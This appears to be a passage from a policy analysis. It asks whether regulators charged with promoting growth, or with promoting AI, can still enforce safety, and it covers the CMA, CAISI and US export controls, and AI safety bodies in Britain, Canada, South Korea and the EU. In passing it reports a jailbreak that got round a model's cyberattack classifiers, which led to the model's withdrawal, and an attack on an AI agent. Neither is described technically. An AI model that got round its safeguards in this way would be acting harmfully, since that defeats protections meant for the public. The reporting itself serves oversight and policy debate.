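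The CMA does not seem to have been under the growth duty, so ministers did not need the duty to put pressure on it. In May 2025 they gave it a formal steer towards growth. Its growth goals now commit it to choosing "the lightest-touch, fastest tool" that can deal with a market problem. In merger and digital markets cases, it will also consider whether action by other countries already protects British consumers.

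Some of this change began in 2024, while Bokkerink was still chair, when the CMA launched a programme to make its work quicker and more predictable. The programme followed years of complaints about slow merger reviews, which may have been fair. His removal is therefore weak evidence that pressure changed the CMA's decisions, but good evidence of what ministers were prepared to do. The head of any other regulator could conclude that they might be removed too, as NRC commissioners did after Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson five months later.

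A regulator can better resist such pressure if ministers cannot easily remove its head. The planned steers would at least make some of the pressure visible, because Parliament can examine a written instruction more easily than a private conversation.

### Looking for an enforcement decision

There seems to be no public example of a regulator dropping or softening an enforcement decision because of the growth duty. Some of the five regulators that told the Audit Office they had changed their decisions might have meant enforcement decisions, but they could equally have meant decisions about licences or price limits.

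One case in finance comes close to showing that a duty to consider growth can affect enforcement. In 2024 the FCA proposed to announce more of its ongoing investigations and name the firms involved. Banks and ministers protested that this would make London less attractive, and the FCA dropped the plan in March 2025. But the FCA gave the lack of agreement as its reason, and many people thought the plan was unfair to firms that might turn out to be innocent. The FCA's competitiveness objective also applies to its rules and general policies rather than to individual cases, so its influence on a particular fine would be indirect.

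The lack of an example is weaker evidence than the government might like, because regulators rarely publish the cases they decide not to bring. An official who lets a firm off with a warning can also say that a fine would have been disproportionate, which was already a valid reason before the duty existed.

At least one regulator has become tougher since it came under the duty. Ofwat came under it in May 2024 and a year later fined Thames Water £122.7 million, the largest fine Ofwat had ever imposed, mostly for failures in handling sewage. By then the public was furious about the state of Britain's rivers, and that anger probably influenced Ofwat far more than the duty did.

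## AI testing and export control in the US Department of Commerce

Promoting growth is already the US Department of Commerce's main job, so it doesn't need a growth duty. Its mission, quoted in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". The department also tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and in June 2026 it made a leading American developer withdraw two models from the market.

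### What the department does about AI

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, oversees four kinds of AI work. Only export control gives his officials the power to stop a company from doing something.

| Work | Office | What the office does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export promotion | International Trade Administration | Helps American companies sell AI abroad | None, though it can offer or withhold help |
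| Export control | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Decides which chips and other technology need a licence before foreigners can have them | Licences, with civil and criminal penalties |
| Standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Publishes technical standards and guidelines | None, because companies choose whether to follow them |
| Model testing | CAISI, which is part of NIST | Tests models, mainly for risks to national security | None, because developers take part by agreement |

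The American AI exports programme, which President Trump created in July 2025 to sell chips, models and software abroad as a package, combines promotion with export control. Companies the government selects get export credit, diplomatic support and quicker reviews of their export licences, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The reviewers will know that the government wants the sale to happen, though a quick review can still be strict.

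CAISI has promotional tasks of its own. In February 2026 it began work on standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Some of this work is security research, but NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim and includes plans to meet with companies about obstacles to adopting AI. CAISI also describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, as Hatheway notes. It would therefore keep a mild dual mandate even if Congress moved it out of the department.

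### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The placement gave the institute experienced technical colleagues, but NIST is not a regulator, and Congress passed no law to establish the institute or define its powers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

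Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He said that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security for far too long, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would keep testing for what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also promote American companies by defending them against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

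The testing survived the change of name. The attack on ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI praised CAISI for finding, came after it.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that he was removed partly because the administration disliked the company. Chris Fall replaced him. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about the agreements from its website without explanation. The tests seem to have continued. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

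Fall resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story by the Associated Press. By November CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

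The centre is also small. Congress gives it $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer reports $15 million for 2026 and says AISI's budget is almost six times as large. Transformer's figure is higher because it includes money from a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which CAISI is spending over two years. Both comparisons imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million. Congress's $10 million is probably the better guide to what the centre can plan on, because the loan will run out.

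### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too good at hacking to be released to the public without such protection.

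Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they told him to speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, to check the finding, and the agency confirmed it.

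Quartz (2026) reports that Trump personally approved the restrictions and put Lutnick in charge. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic just after five o'clock on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had shut off both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night, Lutnick told him that the shutdown was the goal.

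The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak, and that a White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no warning that officials saw a national security threat before it got a 90-minute deadline.

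The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. The NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic had given the earlier Mythos model to about 50 more organisations than officials had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked.

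### The legal basis and the settlement

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

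Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis was doubtful. The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence, which names countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a ban on all foreigners. Lutnick also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had told companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, so a court may yet rule on the question.

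The letter also avoided review by the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally examine applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). BIS could therefore act quickly, but nobody outside the president's circle had to agree that the action was justified.

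Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on security and to report malicious use. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the department reserved the right to bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments.

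### What CAISI's tests contributed

Accounts conflict over CAISI's part in the decision. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities and that CAISI seems to have tested the model shortly before the shutdown, but that its tests had little influence on the decision. Kessler's account gave CAISI a bigger role. He told the committee that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said such assessments were the job of another part of the department and named CAISI.

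Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied general information about the model while the NSA checked the jailbreak and politicians decided what to do. But Kessler also had a reason to mention CAISI, because the department was facing a lawsuit and a decision based on its own technical tests is easier to defend than one based on a tip from a company's chief executive.

The tests mattered more during the negotiations. An American official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, so the company had to make more. This is close to what a safety regulator does, but CAISI could do it only because BIS was keeping the models off the market.

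Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that strong, withdrawing the model looks harder to justify, though a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a gap worth closing. CAISI could have clarified this by publishing its results, but that same month the administration stopped it from publishing. The public therefore knows CAISI's opinion only from an anonymous official and from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

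### Did a promotional department restrain its own industry?

The Commerce Department took the most advanced public AI model off the market three days after its release. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and explicitly ruled out mandatory licences, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts. The model's removal is strong evidence against the claim that a department in charge of promoting an industry will never restrain it.

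The controls also damaged the department's own campaign to sell American AI abroad. Companies had until 30 June to apply for the AI exports programme, and for most of June foreign buyers could see that Washington might suddenly switch off an American model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the strategy behind the programme was evidently "no longer relevant" to the people making decisions.

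If the department made a mistake, it was probably in being too cautious. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. In the one case where Fable 5 wrote code to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes these abilities as nothing new. If that is right, the controls prevented little harm and deprived people who defend computer systems of a useful tool for almost three weeks.

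On the other hand, officials could not know on 12 June whether somebody would soon find a much worse jailbreak. Pausing the model while few customers depended on it was also less disruptive than withdrawing it six months later would have been.

But the decision is hard to treat as the department's own. Trump approved it, and the first calls went to the White House and the Treasury. The decision also affected a company the administration disliked. In February the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Nobody knows whether Lutnick would have sent the same letter to a company on better terms with the president.

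The nearest comparison is OpenAI. Later in June, the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed but objected that this should not become the norm (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The request was gentler than the export control on Anthropic, but the difference doesn't prove favouritism, because OpenAI had shown the government its model before release and no outside company had reported a jailbreak.

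OpenAI's agreement suggests that the controls made enforcement more credible. The executive order's testing scheme is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. This is an advantage of keeping testing and export control in one department, because a developer that turns CAISI away might expect a letter from BIS. But the threat may fade if a court decides that BIS never had the power.

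The end of the episode fits the usual story about promotional departments even less well. According to Transformer, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had to press the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to the product, even though Commerce is the department responsible for growth.

### Selling chips to China

The department had trouble combining export promotion with export control long before AI. Until the 1980s its International Trade Administration did both. Congress then created a separate under secretary for export control, and in 1987 the department moved the work into a bureau of its own, which later became BIS. The separation is internal, since the heads of both offices still answer to the secretary. In 2018 Congress rewrote the export control law and required officials to fully consider the effect of controls on the economy before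 using them, a requirement that resembles a growth duty.

The hardest current example is the sale of advanced chips to China. Developers need enormous numbers of these chips to train and run AI models, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. Supporters argue that without these sales Chinese developers will build their own chip industry faster, and that the income pays for Nvidia's research. Opponents answer that the chips will help China's army and its hackers, and that China is trying to build its own industry anyway.

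The department has repeatedly changed its controls on selling AI chips to China. It banned the sale of the most advanced chips in October 2022. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. It reversed that decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive met Trump, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

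The payments give the government a financial interest in approving chip sales, as oil revenue gave it an interest in approving drilling at the Minerals Management Service. But that agency's revenue staff worked separately from its inspectors, whereas the president negotiated the price of the chips together with the permission to sell them.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under President George W. Bush, complained in CyberScoop that the bureau which stopped Fable and Mythos also had a permissive policy on selling advanced chips to China. The two decisions can be partly reconciled, because a stolen or jailbroken model could help a hacker the same day, whereas a chip helps only after somebody has trained a model on it. But it is hard to find a view of the risks that justifies barring a programmer in Canada from using Fable 5 while letting a company in Shanghai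 buy H200s.

Other decisions suggest that the department favours promotion. In May 2025 it said it would scrap a Biden-era rule limiting exports of AI chips and models, arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". S&P Global reports that BIS has added no foreign company to its main export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The gap began around the time Trump agreed a trade truce with China's president, Xi Jinping, so diplomacy probably explains it better than a wish to help exporters.

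The department had the same promotional mission when it banned the chips in 2022, allowed the H200 and stopped Fable 5. That mission may make controls harder to impose in general, but it can't explain why they tightened in one year and loosened in another. The president's wishes can explain most of these decisions.

### Why CAISI is weak

People attribute CAISI's weakness to the Commerce Department's promotional mission, to White House control, or to CAISI's lack of legal power and money. Events since 2025 fit some of these explanations better than others.

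| Event | Promotional mission | White House control | Lack of legal power and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name and aims, June 2025 | Fits well, since Lutnick's reasons were promotional | Fits, since a new president had taken office | Explains why Lutnick could do it without Congress |
| Director removed, April 2026 | Fits badly, since nobody accused him of harming growth | Fits well | Explains why no law protected him |
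| Agreements taken off the website, May | Unclear, since the department did it but gave no reason | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Reports no longer published, June | Fits partly, since a bad report could hurt American sales | Fits, though nobody has said publicly who gave the order | Explains why CAISI had to comply |
| Second director's resignation | Unknown | Unknown | Plausible, since the job carried little influence |
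| Staff asked to report to the White House, by November | Fits badly, since it draws them away from the department | Fits well | Explains why an informal request was enough |

The end of publication is the best evidence for the promotional explanation, but even this is mixed, because some of CAISI's reports helped American companies. In 2025, for instance, it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed worse and were less secure than American ones. A department that cared only about sales would have kept publishing reports like that.

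Timing also counts against the promotional explanation. The centre has been in the same department and lacked legal power since 2023, but most of the damage came in 2026. Of the three possible causes, only White House control changed much shortly before the damage.

A lasting condition such as the department's promotional mission can still explain why CAISI was weak to begin with, but BIS works under the same mission and the same secretary, and Anthropic had to obey a letter from BIS within hours. BIS has statutory authority and spends $122 million a year on enforcement alone, about twelve times CAISI's regular budget. Legal power and money can explain the difference between the two offices, but the mission they share can't.

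Money probably matters for the quality of the tests too. Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies kept secret for security reasons. Neither body has legal power, so that can't explain the difference, but AISI has over three times as many staff. As part of its settlement with the government, Anthropic promised a large amount of computing power for government testing. This will help, but it will also make the testers rely on a company they test.

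White House control therefore best explains the events of 2026, and the lack of a statute explains why CAISI could not resist it. The promotional mission seems to have shaped the centre's purpose, especially after June 2025, more than it weakened the tests. Some of the bills now before Congress would give the centre a legal basis and more money. But a law might protect the centre's budget better than its director, since Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner even though the NRC had a statute, a much bigger budget and no promotional task.

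### Reporting to the White House

ABC News reports that some people think working more closely with the White House would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June 2026 give them a decent argument. The decision lay with Trump and a few people around him, and Bessent became the main contact for Amazon's warning even though he doesn't oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out. If CAISI's director had been able to reach them directly, he might have told them that afternoon whether weaker models could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5. They could then have used better information to decide whether to withdraw the model or wait.

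Good access to leaders also seems to help AISI, whose chief technology officer advises the British prime minister. But AISI has its own large budget and still publishes research.

The main problem is that the White House promotes AI at least as eagerly as the Commerce Department does. Its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is in a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." Moving the testers closer to the president would not separate them from promotion, and it would put them under the person who chose to sell H200s to China and whose staff removed the testers' director after four days.

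Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. It could also use them selectively, acting on a bad result for a company it dislikes and ignoring a similar one for a company it favours. Outsiders would have no way to detect either practice as long as CAISI publishes nothing.

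## AI safety bodies inside technology ministries in other countries

AISI still publishes the kind of findings that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing in June 2026. It published such findings for more than two and a half years inside a ministry that was also responsible for growing Britain's AI industry, so it is the best evidence that an AI tester can be candid inside a ministry that promotes AI. South Korea and the European Union have also put AI safety work alongside promotion, and Canada tried to.

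### From the technology ministry to the Cabinet Office

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and put it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT also set up AI Growth Zones (areas for building data centres) and a state fund that invests in British AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

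In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". AISI would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child abuse images, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its models could improve public services, and so became a partner of a company that AISI tests. The new focus doesn't seem to favour the industry, though, because a finding that a model helps people build weapons is at least as awkward for its developer as a finding of bias.

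Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT on his first day. Most of its work on industry went to the business department, while AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. (In October, AISI's website still called it a part of DSIT.) AISI is now separate from the ministry responsible for building up the industry, but it still shares a department with work that promotes AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI moved with AISI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is also supposed to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth.

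The same people also work on both promoting AI and making it safe. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, belongs to both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and his previous title was Minister for AI Opportunities. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September and also advises the taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her role advising the taskforce may help safety, because someone who has seen the test results will be present when it discusses growth.

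The state investment fund poses a more awkward problem for AISI. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the Cabinet Office and the business department now share control of the £500 million fund. The fund has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, a new company that develops AI models. If Ineffable built a very capable model, AISI would have to test a product that its own department had helped to finance.

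The move also had a drawback unrelated to promotion. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Losing many would hurt AISI, because it needs people whom AI companies would happily hire.

### What AISI has found and whom it has embarrassed

AISI's technical staff are meant to give the government its own view of AI's risks. The minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own models. But AISI still relies on the companies for access to those models, and it does joint research with one of the companies, Google DeepMind.

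The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several results that must have been unwelcome to some people. It reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, now match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter gap makes it harder to control dangerous abilities by controlling a few companies, as the US Commerce Department tried to do with Fable 5. AISI's researchers also published a large study of political persuasion in *Science*, in which the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

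AISI gave its bluntest finding in a letter to Burnham on 30 November 2026, writing that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be good enough for much more capable systems. Although "highly uncertain", it believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

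This is far from what one would expect of a captured agency, and the letter may have been uncomfortable for AI companies. But it was also useful to the prime minister. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, and he used it to argue for an international agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

Publishing a finding that embarrassed the government itself would be a harder test for AISI. For example, AISI might discover that a model many civil servants use is easy to hijack. The Cabinet Office is in charge of persuading civil servants to use AI, so publishing the result would hurt AISI's own department. AISI does not seem to have published any such finding. It may have found none, or it may have told ministers privately, which could be the responsible thing to do until somebody fixes the flaw.

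### Why testing says little about enforcement

A critical test result does little harm to a ministry that promotes AI. The company usually fixes the flaw and releases the model more or less on time, and the ministry can cite the fix as proof that British AI is safe. Stopping the release would be riskier for the ministry, because the company might build its next office or data centre elsewhere. AISI has never had the power to stop a release, so nobody knows whether DSIT's ministers would have let it do so.

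AISI needs the companies' goodwill, so it would have a reason to be tactful even if its department had no interest in growth. Moving AISI again would not make it less dependent on that goodwill, but a legal right of access would.

Two parliamentary committees asked for such powers in the autumn of 2026. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single body "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed*, 2026). The committee thought the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, but its main complaint was that nobody coordinates the many regulators that deal with some of AI's harms, and that none of them can test a system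 before release or prevent the release. Much of the report concerns discrimination, which AISI had dropped from its work in 2025.

The regulators were less keen on new powers. They told the committee in February that they mainly needed more money and closer cooperation, and that statutory powers alone could not deal with AI's ethical harms, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The data protection regulator did not consider the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation", as quoted in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Regulators have an interest in keeping their own responsibilities, but they also know their sectors, whereas a single AI regulator would have to learn about hiring, policing and medicine all at once.

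Lord Harper, a Conservative who served in the previous government, objects to a single regulator for another reason. He told the House of Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply a few common principles to AI and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He therefore sees their duty to consider growth as an advantage. This is a reasonable argument if they have been too cautious about AI, though the evidence suggests that the growth duty rarely changes their decisions.

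In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) proposed a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits, if necessary by pausing a company's training or forbidding a release. AISI could then stay on friendly terms with developers while the regulator penalised them. But companies might become less cooperative if they knew their test results would go to the regulator, and ministers who wanted investment could still set lenient limits.

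A year earlier, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, had suggested something narrower in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. They propose a flexible regulator that would cover only the most advanced AI development and work from broad principles. This flexibility makes sense because detailed rules would soon be out of date, but it also makes the regulator's loyalties more important. An inspector's bias can affect a decision about whether a company took reasonable care much more than a check on whether it ran a required test.

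The history Ritchie and colleagues describe gives little reason to expect a new body soon. The government proposed a new regulator for online harms in 2019 but eventually gave the job to Ofcom, an existing regulator. Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the most powerful models and had not done so when they wrote. In its reply to the human rights committee, the government again made no commitment to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or a legal basis for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

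### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's debate over AI has dealt more directly with dual mandates than any other country's. Canadians argued about which department should have an AI regulator, whereas British committees have mostly argued about whether AI needs one.

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's minister for innovation, science and industry, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The act would have imposed duties on companies that made or ran "high-impact" AI systems, with fines for the worst offences of up to C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The minister could have ordered audits and, if a system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, ordered a company to stop using it. He could also have named a senior official of his own department as AI and Data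 Commissioner to help him.

That department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), was also funding the growth of Canadian AI. In December 2024, the government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, the country's best-known developer of language models, under a computing strategy that ISED ran. If the act had been in force, an ISED official might have had to investigate Cohere while colleagues were helping it build a data centre.

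Campaigners criticised this in a joint letter to the minister (held by Canada Commons), calling it "inappropriate for the regulation of AI to fall completely under the auspices of ISED". At the Commons committee that studied the bill, Brad Vis, a Conservative, worried about a conflict between economic development and protecting citizens (transcript at openparliament.ca).

Other objections were about the commissioner's political independence. One witness said the commissioner could not make independent public decisions because the minister would choose who held the post. Two lawyers who testified together also wanted the commissioner to be independent of the ministry, and one of them, David Young, thought Parliament should make the appointment. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2022), a Canadian research centre, wanted the commissioner to answer to Parliament and wanted an independent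 tribunal to impose the penalties.

A commissioner who answered to Parliament, as the federal privacy commissioner does, would have been independent of both the minister and the department's industrial policy, but further from the officials who knew most about AI.

Not all the critics wanted stricter regulation. IT World Canada reported that Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, called the bill "an affront to Parliamentary sovereignty" because it left so much to the minister, and expected a "bloated and unaccountable bureaucracy" inside the department. He agreed with the campaigners that the commissioner was too close to the minister, but he feared that the department might harm companies, while the campaigners feared that it might favour them.

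In a March 2023 companion document, ISED replied that writing the commissioner's role into law would separate it from the department's other activities and let the commissioner build up expertise. The first years would focus mostly on educating companies and helping them comply voluntarily. The proposed internal separation was much like the AEC's in 1961, which did little for public trust. Putting a regulator inside a ministry was not unusual, since Canada's drug regulator also works inside one, though that ministry is responsible for health.

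In November 2023 Champagne offered amendments that gave several of the powers directly to the commissioner instead of the minister. The commissioner could then have acted against a company without the minister's signature. But the minister would still have chosen the commissioner, and critics kept asking for further changes. OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, relayed the Assembly of First Nations' complaint that the commissioner was not independent.

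The bill never became law. The committee was still working through the privacy part when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended every unfinished government bill. The dispute over the commissioner probably slowed the bill, but so did arguments about a privacy tribunal and about how little the government had consulted before introducing it. After the election that spring, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that he would not bring the act back as it was and that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. He works from the same department, which also houses Canada's AI safety institute. The institute opened in November 2024 to do research and has no power over companies.

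### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has passed an AI law of the kind Canada dropped, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act's full name covers both the development of AI and the creation of a foundation of trust, and the Ministry of Science and ICT is in charge of both.

To promote AI, the ministry writes a national AI plan every three years and supports data centres, training data and small AI companies. It also runs a competition to build Korean models that can rival American ones. In August 2025 it chose five teams and offered them computing power. One team came from LG's AI laboratory, which the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had led until that summer.

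The same ministry enforces the safety rules. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI. If a system is "high-impact", for example because it screens loan applications or helps run a power station, they must also manage its risks and keep a human in charge. A company unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess the models' risks and prepare for accidents.

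If officials suspect a violation, they can demand documents, inspect the company and order it to stop or correct what it is doing. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The same fine applies to a company that fails to tell people about its use of AI and to a large foreign company that fails to appoint a representative in Korea. A fine of that size would be trivial for LG or Google. The order would matter more, at least to a company that cared about its reputation or hoped for government contracts.

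The ministry has so far concentrated on advising companies, publishing guidelines and opening a help desk. Before the act took effect, it promised not to impose fines for at least a year and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as when somebody had died. This may be the leniency that critics of dual mandates predict, but a regulator with no promotional task might have done the same, because small companies complained that they didn't yet understand the rules. The ministry's actions after the grace period will be better evidence, especially if the first serious case involves one of the companies it chose to build a national model.

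### The European Commission's AI Office

The European AI Office has far greater powers. It is a directorate of DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital policy. Some of its units supervise the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, while others help European companies to develop and use AI. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand access to a model, order the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. DG Connect also enforces the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025. The fine shows that DG Connect will punish a technology company, but X is American, so it isn't a company that DG Connect was trying to help. An order against Mistral, the French developer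 that European politicians most often describe as their answer to OpenAI, would be much better evidence that DG Connect will enforce safety rules against companies it promotes.

### Why the record supports only weak conclusions

| | Home ministry | Promotional task there | Safety powers | Action against an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | DSIT until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office | AI Growth Zones and investment at DSIT; AI strategy and public-sector use at the Cabinet Office | None; tests by agreement | Reports flaws, but cannot order anything |
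| Canada: AI and Data Commissioner | ISED (planned) | Funding for AI companies and computing power | Audits and orders to stop, under the amended bill | None, because the bill failed |
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | The ministry itself | National AI plan, computing power, support for chosen developers | Inspections, orders and fines of up to 30 million won | No fines during the first year, by the ministry's own promise |
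| EU: AI Office | DG Connect, part of the European Commission | Programmes to develop and spread European AI | Access to models, orders to withdraw them, fines of up to 3% of revenue | No public fine known by early December 2026 |

None of the four bodies has yet had to decide whether to stop a company that its own ministry wants to succeed, which is the decision that matters most. AISI could not stop a company, the Canadian commissioner never existed, and the Korean ministry has postponed its fines. Only the AI Office could have imposed a large penalty in 2026, and it had had that power for about four months.

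Four months without a fine is almost no evidence that the AI Office is soft on the industry. If a strict office would fine one developer a year on average and a soft one would fine one every two years, the strict office would still have a 72% chance of fining nobody in its first four months, compared with 85% for the soft one. Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely should now think there is a 54% chance that the office is soft.

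The four also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of their ministries. AISI has published the most findings, but it also has the most money of the testing institutes, good access to the prime minister and three years of practice. South Korea's fines are low partly because legislators set them in the act, so they are evidence of what the legislators wanted, not of how the ministry would behave with more power.

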